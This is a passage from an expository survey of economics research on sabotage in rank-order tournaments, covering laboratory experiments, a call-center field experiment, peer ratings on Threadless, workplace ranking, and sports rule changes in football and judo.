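These patterns make it unlikely that students were just confused or bored. Harder-working students also tended to sabotage more, up to a point, which is not how bored people usually behave. Charness and colleagues used neutral wording and did not recruit their own students, to avoid signalling what they expected. But, as in other experiments of this kind, some students may have used the options only because they were available.

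### Status, envy or pleasure in destruction

Charness and colleagues think the students valued status for its own sake. A student might enjoy being first, or might want future co-workers to see a good record. The experiment does not separate these two reasons because it always displayed the record. Giving students private feedback and keeping no record would separate them.

Another possible motive is envy. Grund and Sliwka (2002), in *Envy and Compassion in Tournaments*, add it to the two-player model. The loser suffers α for every unit of money by which the winner's pay exceeds his own, and the winner feels β of compassion for every unit by which she is ahead. The gap between winning and losing is then worth

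(W₁ − W₂) × (1 + α − β)

instead of just W₁ − W₂. Experiments usually find that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is larger than β and the gap grows. In the earlier example, with a prize spread of 10, each worker supplied 1 unit of effort and 0.25 units of sabotage. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the spread feels like 13, and they supply 1.3 and 0.325 units. A spiteful winner, who enjoys the loser's lower pay, has a negative β, which increases both amounts further.

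If the prizes are equal, though, the whole expression is zero no matter how envious the workers are, so envy of pay cannot explain sabotage by students who all earned the same wage. Grund and Sliwka describe an earlier model by Kräkel (2000), *Relative Deprivation in Rank-Order Tournaments*, in which contestants care only about avoiding relative deprivation, a feeling related to envy. Such a model would apply to the students only if the deprivation came from falling behind in output.

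Someone who dislikes being outperformed may want to shrink a rival's lead even when he can't overtake her, whereas someone who cares about rank gains nothing unless the order changes. Students mainly targeted the person directly above them, which is more consistent with a concern for rank. But that person is often close enough to overtake, so a better test would compare victims with equal leads in cases where overtaking them changed the saboteur's place and cases where it didn't.

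Third, some people may simply enjoy destroying things. Charness and colleagues report that most participants in a money-burning experiment by Zizzo and Oswald (2001) destroyed other people's money, even though it cost them some of their own. They also report that up to 40% of participants destroyed others' money in a money-burning experiment by Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), particularly when they could hide it. People who destroy for pleasure can be expected to harm those above and below them alike, and to continue when nobody can see a ranking.

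Some money-burning seems to come from resentment rather than pleasure. In *Do Discriminatory Pay Regimes Unleash Antisocial Behavior?*, Grosch and Rau (2017) had 252 students count zeros for eight minutes and then let them destroy up to six of a partner's canteen vouchers at no cost to themselves. In one version, the experimenters randomly excluded half the students from a contest for bonuses. The excluded students, who earned nothing, destroyed more vouchers than those who had earned bonuses. When everyone could compete, this difference disappeared. Grosch and Rau attribute the destruction mainly to resentment of undeserved pay, a motive that equal wages would remove.

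The motives would lead to different patterns of harm:

| Motive | If pay is equal | If nobody sees output or rank | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Continues | Stops | Rivals whose loss changes the order |
| Envy of pay | Stops | Continues if pay is unequal | Anyone who earns more |
| Dislike of being outperformed | Continues | Stops | Anyone ahead, even out of reach |
| Pleasure in destruction | Continues | Continues | Anyone |

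The obvious test is therefore to let people sabotage without ever showing them how anyone did. Charness and colleagues did not run this test, but in one version of their experiment, students deciding whether to sabotage saw only rough scores for their co-workers, within two units of the truth. Half of the students still sabotaged at least once, about as many as when they saw exact scores. But the rough scores gave them a good idea of who was ahead, so this does not show what they would have done with no ranking at all.

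Status is the best explanation for most of what the students did, and the main evidence is whom they targeted. Without a version in which the ranking was hidden, it is impossible to say how much sabotage would have remained.

### Later studies of ranking and harm

Most research on rank feedback measures only performance. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* found that ranking improved the performance of both students and full-time employees, especially those more willing to take risks. *How Does Salient Academic Rank Affect Student Performance?* (Megalokomomou and Zhang, 2024) examines how Chinese middle-school pupils perform when they and their parents become more aware of their rank. Rank feedback can also reduce effort, as it did among salespeople in a field experiment by Barankay (2012), cited by Charness and colleagues. An increase in average performance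 does not rule out sabotage, because people may work harder and also undermine each other.

Few studies look at harm when only rank is at stake. One of them, *Rivals without a cause?* (2020), co-written by Jan Woike, found that relative feedback led to destructive competition even though the participants' incentives were aligned. According to *Feedback culture* (2020), a Max Planck Society summary, the researchers think feedback on the whole group's performance may work better than ranking its members.

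Firms often give awards that carry status but little or no money. *When winners are losers* (2023) describes an international study in which recipients of awards such as employee of the month performed worse afterwards. Runjing Lu, one of its authors, says that in many cases co-workers undermined the winners. If so, a symbolic prize can make its recipient a target, much as a promotion would. But the drop in performance doesn't by itself measure the harm done by co-workers, since some winners may relax after winning.

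Chun, Sherf and Slepian (2023) found that comparative feedback, whether good or bad, strengthened zero-sum beliefs, in which one person's gain is another's loss among colleagues. This could make even high-ranked people less cooperative, but the finding concerns beliefs, and people may not act on them.

Classroom studies provide more evidence about cooperation, but the students usually stand to gain something besides rank. *Class Peers as Competitors and Educators* found that in American high schools with strong rank-based rewards, adding stronger classmates led high performers to spend less time on homework and eliminated the benefit of learning from peers. Weaker students, who had little chance of an award, were largely unaffected. Burleigh and Meegan (2017), in *Risky prospects and risk aversion tendencies*, point out that when teachers grade on a curve, helping a classmate can lower a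 student's own grade only if the two are close in standing. This resembles the pattern of sabotage among the French students, but a lower grade is a material loss, and declining to help is at most indirect evidence of sabotage.

Many online platforms publish leaderboards that carry no prize, so they would be a natural place to look for sabotage motivated by rank alone. The design contests that Riedl and colleagues studied don't settle whether it occurs, since the entrants were also competing to win. For now, the evidence that rank alone leads to sabotage comes mainly from laboratory experiments, where harming someone is cheap and anonymous.

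### Equal pay with a published ranking

A taste for rank is easy to add to the two-player model. If a worker values finishing ahead as much as R in money, his condition for sabotage becomes

(W₁ − W₂ + R) × g(0) = marginal cost of sabotage

The same sum determines his effort. If R is 2 and costs are as in the earlier example, each worker still supplies 0.2 units of effort and 0.05 units of sabotage when the prizes are equal.

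Lazear's case for pay compression still holds when workers value rank for its own sake, but the employer should compress pay further. In the example with sabotage but no taste for rank, a prize spread of 6 maximizes the net gain from work. If finishing ahead is itself worth 2, the best spread is 4. If it is worth more than 6, even equal prizes leave too strong an incentive to finish ahead, and the employer would do better to make the ranking less prominent or stop publishing it.

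Charness and colleagues suggest that firms may do better to tie pay to performance, since equal pay does not prevent sabotage and motivates people less. Their experiment gives little support for this, because every version paid a flat wage. They acknowledge that prizes could either increase sabotage or give competitive people a more direct way to satisfy their wish to win. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage was about twice as high under unequal prizes as under equal pay, so equal pay probably reduces sabotage even if it doesn't eliminate it.

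Charness and colleagues note that people who work close together may compare themselves with each other even when their employer withholds the ranking. An employer who stops publishing the ranking may therefore have little effect on sabotage in an office where everyone can see who gets the most done.

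## Evidence from workplaces and peer evaluation

Saboteurs try to hide what they do, so few employees would admit in a survey to undermining their colleagues. Researchers who study real workplaces therefore look for indirect signs. Some ask employees how much their colleagues help each other. Others check workers' reports against records the workers don't know about, or compare how people rate competitors with how they rate work when they have nothing to gain.

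### Promotion prizes and helping

*Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1993) uses a 1988 survey of non-supervisory employees at 23 Australian workplaces, most of them in manufacturing. Of 2,066 employees who received the survey, 839 returned usable answers. A researcher visited each workplace and sorted most respondents into groups who did similar jobs near each other. The main analysis covers 723 people in 82 such groups.

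The survey measured helping by asking workers how often their colleagues refused "to let other workers use their equipment, tools or machinery", so that no one had to rate their own helpfulness. Of the 723 respondents, 56% answered "never" and 9% answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

Promotion prizes were harder to measure because the survey did not record them. Drago and Garvey predicted each worker's weekly pay from schooling, time in the job, occupation, hours and similar factors, and treated any pay above the prediction as a gain from past promotions. For example, if a fifth of a group earned $100 a week more than predicted, the group's prize would be $20 a week. Some of this extra pay may instead be a reward for skills that the survey missed.

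Workers helped each other less in groups with larger prizes. The effect was strongest in groups whose members had been in their jobs longest, where the average prize was about $30 a week. A typical worker in these groups had a 51.5% chance of reporting that colleagues never refused to share. Raising the prize to about $63 would lower that chance to 41.6%, or to 47.3% after accounting for interactions between the prize and other features of the job. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate for long-serving groups is no longer statistically significant after controlling for differences between workplaces, although the estimate for all groups together is.

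Drago and Garvey's model also predicts that prizes reduce helping by less when supervisors notice who helped. Each unit of help sets a helper back one unit relative to his rival if the supervisor gives him no credit, but leaves his relative position unchanged if the supervisor credits him with half of it. In the survey, prizes reduced helping by less in groups that met frequently with their supervisor to discuss targets, which fits this prediction.

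People in groups with larger prizes reported being absent less, and unequal pay itself had no significant relationship with helping, which suggests that workers did not simply resent unequal pay and do less of everything. Employers who depend on cooperation may choose small prizes for that reason, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Drago and Garvey acknowledge that their estimates could be biased because firms choose their own pay schemes.

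Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude from this study that sabotage matters in practice, but a refusal to lend tools is only indirect evidence of it. Prizes can reduce helping even among workers who don't want to hold anyone back. In Drago and Garvey's model, a larger prize gives workers a reason to spend more time on their own jobs, which leaves less time to help colleagues. Brown and Heywood (2009), in *Helpless in finance*, found that finance employees on individual performance pay earned significantly more if they said they did not help co-workers. Because their pay depended on their own performance, they had a reason not to help even without a ranking.

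Piece rates did not reduce helping in Australia, however, although they should have if time were the whole explanation. In the 1993 version, piece rates were associated with more helping among long-serving workers, and in the version that Drago and Garvey published in 1998, piece rates and profit-sharing appear to have had little effect. This makes it more likely that rivalry was part of the reason people helped less when the prizes were large.

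### A call center with a shared list

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) observed sabotage more directly in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*. They hired 81 people through a Chicago job board to work a single two-and-a-half-hour shift telephoning potential donors to a charity. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

Each worker received a list of 198 contacts and instructions to call them in order. A third were "warm" contacts, who had donated in the past three years, and the rest were "cold" contacts from the telephone directory. Warm calls produced a pledge 7.1% of the time and cold calls 0.6%, so a worker who wanted to raise money quickly had an incentive to skip the cold ones. After each call, the worker ticked a box to record the result. A co-worker later retried the contacts marked as not reached.

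A worker who skipped a cold number could tick "no answer", which left an unpromising call for the co-worker. Flory and colleagues count this as sabotage. They call it cheating without sabotage if the worker ticked "wrong number" or "no pledge" instead, because then nobody would call that number again, which hurt the charity but not the co-worker. They detected both by comparing the lists with the phones' dialing records after the workers had gone home. They also secretly replaced the used contacts, so no worker received a worse list.

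Some workers earned a flat $12 an hour. Others each competed against the co-worker who shared their list, and whoever raised more in pledges earned $16 an hour while the other earned $8. A third group competed for the same $8 difference but received a surprise bonus of $8 an hour whether they won or lost. The table shows the percentage of workers who did each of these things at least once.

| | Flat pay | Relative pay | Relative pay with bonus |
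|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a cold number and lied about it | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left a skipped number for the co-worker | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Removed a skipped number from the list | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The share of workers who committed sabotage was twice as high under relative pay, but that means 10 workers rather than 5. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the pay scheme made no difference. The evidence that relative pay increased lying of any kind is much stronger.

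It is also unclear how many of these workers meant to harm their rivals. A worker who wants to win should always leave skipped numbers for the rival, since removing them saves the rival some wasted calls. Yet about as many workers removed numbers as passed them on. Many may have been hurrying to reach the warm contacts and ticked a box without thinking. If so, competition caused the skipping, but the damage to the rival was a side effect. The workers on flat pay who skipped numbers had no prize to win, and may have made mistakes or wanted to avoid tedious calls.

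Few workers used a more damaging option, which was to mark warm contacts they had never called as finished at the end of a shift. This would have deprived the rival of likely donors. They did so for only 0.6% of the 3,301 warm contacts they had not dialed, with four cases under relative pay and three under flat pay. Marking a contact would have taken seconds, and workers had no reason to expect anyone to find out. As in the laboratory, people did much less harm than would have served their own interests. They also seem not to have inflated their own pledges, although that would have been an easy way to win.

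### What the surprise bonus changed

The bonus reduced the share of workers who skipped numbers and lied from 94% to 69%, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Sabotage alone fell by 16 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Flory and colleagues write that the bonus brought misbehavior down to levels similar to those under flat pay. For sabotage, this means only that the 47% rate with the bonus is not significantly different from the 31% rate under flat pay, and with so few workers even a large difference could go undetected.

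The researchers interpret the result as gratitude that extended to co-workers as well as the employer. Workers who received the bonus were more likely than others on relative pay to write notes that would help later callers, such as when to ring back (88% compared with 63%). But the bonus also raised a loser's pay from $8 to $16 an hour, so workers who needed the money may have felt less pressure to win. Advertising $16 as the base wage to some workers, so that it came as no surprise, would help to separate the two explanations.

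By contrast, generous pay in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment made workers try harder but did not reduce sabotage. The two experiments differ in many ways, and the call center result is too imprecise to contradict the earlier one.

Flory and colleagues found signs that men responded more than women to relative pay. Under relative pay, the share of men who skipped numbers and lied rose by 67 percentage points, compared with 21 points for women. Because the comparison included only 32 workers, they treat this as a pattern for others to check.

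Flory and colleagues also let another 17 workers choose between flat and relative pay, and 16 chose flat pay. The Indian vegetable packers avoided steep prizes mainly when their rivals judged them, so the callers may have worried about sabotage too. But the callers would also have had to wait a few days for the winner's bonus, and the researchers did not ask why they chose as they did.

The callers worked for one evening and had no career with the employer to protect, which should make them more willing to misbehave than permanent staff. But they were raising money for charity and had little time to develop grudges or learn what they could get away with.

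### Rating a competitor's work

Peer evaluation is probably the easiest way to sabotage someone. A saboteur needs no technical skill or access to the rival's work, and a low mark takes no longer to give than a high one. If anyone asks, he can say he didn't like the work. The packers and the students who stuffed envelopes both marked down their rivals, but experimenters had arranged those contests.

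Riedl and colleagues studied real contests at Threadless, a company that holds weekly T-shirt design contests and lets its online community rate the entries from 0 to 5 stars. It prints several of the highest-rated designs each week and pays their designers. The data cover 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to about 154,000 designs between 2001 and 2011. The ratings were anonymous to other members, but Threadless gave the researchers access to them.

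A zero might be an honest opinion, so Riedl and colleagues made two comparisons at once. They compared each designer's ratings in weeks when he had an entry with his ratings in other weeks, which accounts for designers who are always harsh. They also compared competitors' ratings of each design with non-competing designers' ratings of the same design, which accounts for its quality. They inferred sabotage if designers gave more zeros when they were competing.

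On average, competing made a designer 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a zero, which is the opposite of what a self-interested contestant should do. But the effect differed greatly by skill, which Riedl and colleagues measured as the average rating of a designer's earlier entries. The next table uses their estimates to show how competing changes the chance of giving a zero, in percentage points, for designers somewhat below and somewhat above the average of about 2.3 stars.

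| | Rival's past average: 1.5 stars | Rival's past average: 3 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's past average: 1.5 stars | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| Rater's past average: 3 stars | −0.7 | +2.2 |

Skilled designers were harsher towards skilled rivals and lenient towards weak ones. This matches Riedl and colleagues' model, which predicts that the strongest contestants mainly sabotage each other. Past winners were also especially likely to give zeros to other past winners. For the most skilled pairs, the increase reached 6 points, but this figure is less reliable than the ones in the table because very few designers were that skilled.

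Self-interest doesn't explain the leniency towards weaker designers, since a higher score for any rival slightly reduces a designer's own chance of winning. Riedl and colleagues suggest that designers use their generosity to weak competitors to excuse their harshness to strong ones. Designers may also enjoy encouraging beginners when it barely hurts their own chances.

In 2005, Threadless doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced the change on the day it took effect. Before the change, competing designers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a rating of zero. Over the next six months, that gap shrank by 2.2 points, to about 1.5, which is good evidence that the prize influenced the ratings. On average, the larger prize made competing designers less generous, but not hostile. It may also have attracted more competitive people, in which case individual designers may have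 changed their behavior less than the figures suggest.

These small changes in probability can matter when many people vote. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without sabotage a different design would have come first in 12% of contests, and in 25% of close ones. Designers' ratings of their own work changed which design came first in only 1.4% of contests, even though most contestants rated their own designs and almost always gave them five stars. Each contestant could rate their own design only once, and most of their rivals also rated their own. Since Threadless chose several winners a week from among the top designs, a change in first place did not always change who got paid.

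Riedl and colleagues also found that designers in the least skilled fifth were 16% less likely to enter the next week's contest if they had suffered substantially more sabotage (by one standard deviation), while those in the most skilled fifth were 12% more likely to. If this is right, sabotage does not drive the most skilled people out of such contests, although Münster's model suggests it can. Riedl and colleagues think that skilled designers find fierce competition exciting and may see the sabotage as proof that others consider them serious rivals.

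But Threadless never showed designers their individual ratings, only the average and the number of votes. The analysis takes both into account, so it is not obvious how designers could have known about the sabotage. Perhaps they guessed from a score lower than they expected. Designers who were becoming more active may also have attracted more hostile votes and would have entered again anyway.

### Competition among reviewers

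Scientists also judge the work of people they compete with for publication and funding. In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested how competition affects such reviews by inviting 144 people to a laboratory to create and review art in a simplified version of scientific publishing. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*.

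Balietti and colleagues found that competition led to more innovative and diverse work, but also to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. According to Times Higher Education, participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more work under competition, but the work they accepted was no better. Balietti thought this was most likely because strategic reviewers had rejected good art.

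The lower agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of sabotage, because people may disagree more about unusual work even when they judge it honestly. The lack of improvement in quality is stronger evidence, because stricter but honest reviewers should have raised the standard of accepted work.

### Ranking at Microsoft

Microsoft's former ranking system is the best-known example of a workplace scheme blamed for sabotage, but the evidence is testimony. Top-ranked employees received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer said that people responsible for features would openly sabotage others' efforts. He said he had learned to seem courteous while withholding just enough information to keep colleagues from overtaking him in the rankings.

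His account of his own behavior is more credible than his account of other people's, because he admits to something that reflects badly on him. It also illustrates why managers and researchers find such behavior hard to detect. But one engineer's account can't show how common it was, and employees also withhold information from each other in firms that don't rank them. Critics have blamed the review system in part for Microsoft's decline after 2000, but a company of that size can decline for many other reasons.

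Microsoft abolished the system after heavy criticism. Comparing how much its teams shared information before and after would be much better evidence, especially if some teams had dropped the ranking earlier than others. Knowing who the victims were would also help, since a system that rewards the top and threatens the bottom gives people reasons to harm weak colleagues as well as strong ones.

### Executives paid relative to competitors

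The rivals may also be other firms, as when an executive's bonus depends on his company's performance relative to a list of competitors. Suppose a manager receives 1% of his own firm's profit minus 0.5% of a rival's. If a price war costs his firm $1 million and the rival $3 million, his pay falls by $10,000 because of his own firm's loss but rises by $15,000 because of the rival's, so he gains $5,000 overall.

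It would be hard to show that an executive had done this. Price cuts hurt competitors but benefit customers, and firms often cut prices for ordinary commercial reasons. Finding that firms compete more aggressively with rivals on the bonus list than with similar firms off it would be weak evidence, because boards tend to choose their closest competitors for such lists, and a firm would probably compete hardest with them however its executives were paid. A stronger test would compare how aggressively a firm competed with a rival before and after the board added that rival to the list, provided that the board had not added it because the two firms had started to compete more closely.

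## Evidence from sports when the rules change

When a footballer trips an opponent or a judo fighter bends back an opponent's finger, the referee penalizes it in public and often records who did it and when. Most workplaces keep no such records, so researchers have far more data on sabotage in sport, even though players get away with some fouls. Palacios-Huerta (2019), in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, adds that athletes are experienced professionals with simple goals and a lot at stake, so their behaviour is less open to the objections raised against experiments on students.

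Governing bodies also sometimes change the rules for everyone at once. This avoids a problem with the Australian survey of helping, where firms had chosen their own pay schemes. Rule changes can alter the prize for winning or the penalty for a foul. The theory predicts that athletes will foul more when the prize rises or the penalty falls.

### Three points for a win

Football leagues traditionally gave two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. Before the 1994 World Cup, FIFA, the sport's world governing body, raised a win to three points to encourage attacking play. Leagues everywhere had to adopt the change from 1995, and Spain's did so in the 1995/96 season.

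How this affects a team depends on the score. Suppose a match has time left for at most one more goal. The table shows how many points that goal would be worth.

| | Gain from scoring, old rule | Gain from scoring, new rule | Loss from conceding, old rule | Loss from conceding, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One goal ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One goal behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

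A team that is level has twice as much reason to attack as before. A team that is ahead has twice as much reason to stop its opponent from scoring, by good defending or fouling. The incentives of a team that is behind don't change.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, studied the effect of the 1995 rule change in the Spanish league. Styles of play change over the years, so differences between matches before and after 1995 could have other causes. To account for this, they compared the teams' behaviour in the league with the same teams' behaviour in a second competition, where incentives had not changed. If fouls had risen by three a match in the league and by one in the other competition, for example, they would have attributed two of the three extra fouls to the new rule.

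Teams did attack more, with more shots at goal and more corners. They also committed more fouls and received more yellow cards, which referees show for more serious or repeated offences. The two changes cancelled out, and the number of goals stayed the same. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts at goal, as expected from the table.

The change reduced attendance. Teams that sabotaged more drew smaller crowds at away games. The home club lost those spectators, so the visiting club had little financial reason to stop sabotaging.

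Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, compared red cards in the Spanish league in the last season under the old rule and the first under the new one. A player who receives a red card must leave the field, and his team plays on without him. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers found an increase in red cards for teams that were winning, and attributed it to the points system. The increase among winning teams helps to rule out the possibility that referees simply became stricter in 1995, because stricter referees should have sent off more players from losing teams too. But the study covers only one season on each side of the change, so something else that affected winning teams could still be responsible.

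Prieto-Rodríguez also suggested that the rule matters more at a World Cup, where each team plays only three matches in the first round, compared with 38 in a league season. Winning a match matters more there, but losing a player to a red card does too, so it isn't obvious that players would foul more.

In Argentina, the three-point rule seems to have reduced scoring. Mendoza and Rosas (2015), in *The Consequences of the Three-Point Rule in Argentine Professional Soccer*, found fewer goals and more draws. Their comparison group was teams in danger of relegation to a lower division, which they assumed the new rule did not affect. That assumption is strong, since those teams may have had their own reasons to change how they played. Data on goals and draws also don't distinguish more fouling from more defending. Varela Quintana, del Corral and Prieto Rodríguez (2018) note that earlier theory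 and evidence suggest the rule made home teams more defensive, which could reduce scoring without any sabotage.

### A free first offence in judo

*Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Natural Experiment* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) studies a judo reform that lowered the penalty for sabotage, whereas the Spanish reform raised the prize.

A judo fighter wins immediately with an ippon, which referees award for a perfect throw or for holding the opponent down for 25 seconds. If neither fighter scores an ippon, the one with the best lesser score wins. Until 2009 the lesser scores were, from best to worst, the waza-ari, the yuko and the koka, and one yuko beat any number of kokas. Referees punish a minor offence with a shido, which counts as a score for the opponent.

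At the start of 2009, the International Judo Federation abolished the koka. This meant that a fighter's first shido no longer cost anything.

| Fighter's offence | Opponent's score before 2009 | Opponent's score from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First shido | Koka | None |
| Second shido | Yuko | Yuko |
| Third shido | Waza-ari | Waza-ari |
| Fourth shido | Ippon | Ippon |

Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 1,422 fights at the World Championships of 2007 and 2009.

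| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with no shido | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| Fighters with one | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average number per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first shido | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights in which a shido decided the result | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The average number of shidos more than doubled. It had been falling at World Championships between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an earlier trend. Many fights end early with an ippon, before the fighters have had much time to break the rules. In the other fights, the share of fighters without a shido fell from 49.6% to 23.3%.

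The largest increase was in fighters with two or more shidos. The penalties don't explain this, because the second shido became more severe relative to the first. It now raised the opponent's score from nothing to a yuko, rather than from a koka to a yuko. A fighter who considered only the penalties should have committed the first offence, which no longer gave the opponent a score, and then stopped. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters committed the first offence as soon as they were in difficulty, and then got into difficulty again later in the fight.

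Referees could also have caused this pattern. A referee who knows that the first shido is harmless may award it sooner and for lesser offences, and then feel bound to judge later offences by the same standard. The share of fighters whose penalties gave their opponent a score changed little, from 33.7% in 2007 to 30.3% in 2009. This could be because fighters limited the risk they took or because referees disliked deciding fights by penalty.

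Abolishing the koka also reduced the reward for attacking, because weak throws that used to earn one now earned nothing. This may have led some fighters to obstruct their opponents instead of attacking. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence about the effect of the whole reform than about that of lighter penalties alone.

Fighters committed more offences against better opponents. Balafoutas and colleagues ranked the fighters in each weight class and estimated how rank affected the number of shidos. The effect of facing the best fighter instead of the worst was almost three quarters as large as the effect of the rule change. Better fighters also committed fewer offences, though a fighter's own ability mattered less than the opponent's. The reform had about the same effect on strong and weak fighters, and on men and women.

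These results resemble Münster's prediction that contestants mainly sabotage the strongest rival, but they don't test it, because a judo fighter has only one opponent. They are better evidence that people turn to sabotage when they are outclassed.

Balafoutas and colleagues also surveyed about 80 spectators at a 2011 tournament in Amsterdam, who rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. "I am happy when a fight is decided by Ippon" scored 4.55, and a preference for scores that came from attacks scored 4.16. The wish to see as many shidos (penalties) as possible scored 1.47, though fans of any sport would probably give a low rating to a statement like that.

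After the reform, the share of fights decided by an ippon, waza-ari or yuko from an attack fell from 79.6% to 75.1%, so spectators saw fewer of the endings they preferred. The loss seems modest, because the share of fights that ended with an ippon, their favourite ending, was 58.9% in 2007 and 60.4% in 2009.

### Why the weaker side might foul more

In the basic two-player model, a stronger and a weaker contestant sabotage each other equally. But in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013) predict that the weaker contestant sabotages more. Their result depends on effort and sabotage being substitutes, so that a contestant who does more of one wants to do less of the other.

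Suppose, for illustration, that effort μ and sabotage s together cost a team

μ²/2 + s²/2 + μs/2

The last term makes them substitutes, because each unit of effort raises the cost of the next unit of sabotage by half a unit, and vice versa. Moving one unit ahead of the opponent is worth 1 to either team. A unit of sabotage achieves this for both, while a unit of effort moves the favourite ahead by 1.5 units and the underdog by 1. The favourite's best choice satisfies

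μ + s/2 = 1.5 and s + μ/2 = 1

which gives 1.33 units of effort and 0.33 of sabotage. For the underdog, both right-hand sides are 1, and it supplies 0.67 units of each. The underdog therefore does half as much work as the favourite and twice as much sabotage. Without the last term in the cost, each team would do 1 unit of sabotage, and the difference in ability would affect only how hard they worked.

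An early version by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, also called *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, tested this on 765 matches in Germany's top football division between 2005 and 2008. It used betting odds to identify the favourites, successful tackles to measure productive effort and fouls to measure sabotage. Favourites relied more on tackles and underdogs more on fouls. Uneven matches were also less intense, as expected if teams try less hard when the result is in little doubt.

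But ability could produce the same figures without any difference in strategy. A stronger team usually has the ball for longer, so its opponent defends more and has more chances to foul. Comparing fouls per minute of defending would correct for this. Better players also win more tackles without trying any harder, so the comparison would also need a measure of effort that depends less on skill, such as how far the players ran.

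*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023), a study of European football, also used betting odds but accounted for changes in the score during the match. When the teams were unevenly matched, favourites who were losing badly increased their unsporting play more than losing underdogs did. This is compatible with the German result, since underdogs may foul more on average while favourites react more strongly to losing. A team several goals behind has little to gain from fouling, so frustration explains the favourites' behaviour better than strategy does.

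The same study found the most yellow cards when one goal separated the teams. This fits the theory better, because a single attack could then change the result.

### Handicaps and the closeness of the contest

In handicap races, officials even up the contest by making the better horses carry more weight. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The hidden perils of affirmative action*, studied British horse racing and found that handicapping led to more interference between runners.

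The earlier two-player example shows why this could happen. When one worker was 8 units ahead, a unit of either effort or damage was worth only about 0.13 to each of them. If the employer cancels the lead by adjusting the scores, a unit is worth 1, and both workers put in much more effort and do much more damage. The next table shows the results for each worker, not counting the initial lead.

| | One worker 8 units ahead | Lead cancelled |
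|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.13 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Output after sabotage | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Net gain after costs | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| Net gain if sabotage were impossible | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Cancelling the lead is still worthwhile, but sabotage offsets most of the benefit. An employer who looked only at output would greatly overestimate how well the handicap had worked.

Interference in a horse race is not always deliberate. If a handicap works, the horses finish closer together, and horses that run close together are more likely to bump into each other whatever their jockeys intend. Studying horses with no real chance of winning could help separate accidents from sabotage. Their jockeys would have little to gain from sabotage, but accidents should be about as common among them as among leaders running equally close together.

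Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that organizers may hesitate to use affirmative action if it increases sabotage. Racing handicaps are a fairly distant comparison, since they adjust for each horse's recent form, while affirmative action usually favours members of a group. *Negative side effects of affirmative action* (Petters and Schröder, 2020) studies a closer case, in which quotas led to distorted evaluations of performance.

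Müller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) found no sign that leaders in two-stage contests used sabotage to protect their position, although a lead that contestants build up themselves should also affect sabotage. This seems to conflict with the increase in red cards for leading teams in Spain. Timing may explain the difference. A team that leads after the first of two stages still has a whole stage to play, so losing a player may hurt it more than it would near the end of a match.

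### Whether fouls measure sabotage

A player who tries harder to win the ball will arrive late more often and trip more opponents, even if he never means to. This is a problem for the Spanish study, because teams attacked more after the reform, which gave their opponents more attacks to stop. Fouls could have risen even if players were no more willing to foul in any given situation. The behaviour of leading teams is harder to explain this way, because they faced fewer attempts at goal after the reform.

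There is also evidence that players foul on purpose. INSEAD Knowledge describes research suggesting that top footballers judge almost instantly whether an attack is dangerous enough to justify the risk of a foul. The research also found that they were 12% more likely to foul when their team was ahead, a larger increase than strictly rational players would show. The researchers think players with a lead feel they have something to lose. If so, leading teams in Spain may have committed some of their fouls out of fear of losing as well as for the extra point.

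Sonnabend and Deutscher found stronger evidence of calculation in German football, where a fifth yellow card brings a one-match ban. Players with four were more likely to get the fifth when the next match was expected to be uneven, so that missing it would matter less, and when the match after that, for which they would return, was expected to be close. Clumsiness would not depend on future opponents, and referees have no obvious reason to consider them.

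This shows that players choose when to risk a yellow card, but not that they do it to harm anyone. A player who wants to serve his ban at a convenient time can get a card for wasting time or arguing with the referee, which hardly affects the opponent. Fouls that stop a promising attack would be a better measure of sabotage than total yellow cards.

Referees are another source of error. *Favoritism and Referee Bias in European Soccer* cites research on American professional basketball in which officials seemed to call more fouls against players of a different race from their own. Palacios-Huerta reports that white referees in English football showed more yellow cards to some groups of non-white players. Such biases matter less in a comparison over time if they stay the same, but a new rule may change how referees behave.

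In 1998, English football made a tackle from behind a sending-off offence. Witt (2005) found that yellow cards increased but red cards did not, which could mean that players switched to lesser offences or that referees were reluctant to send players off.

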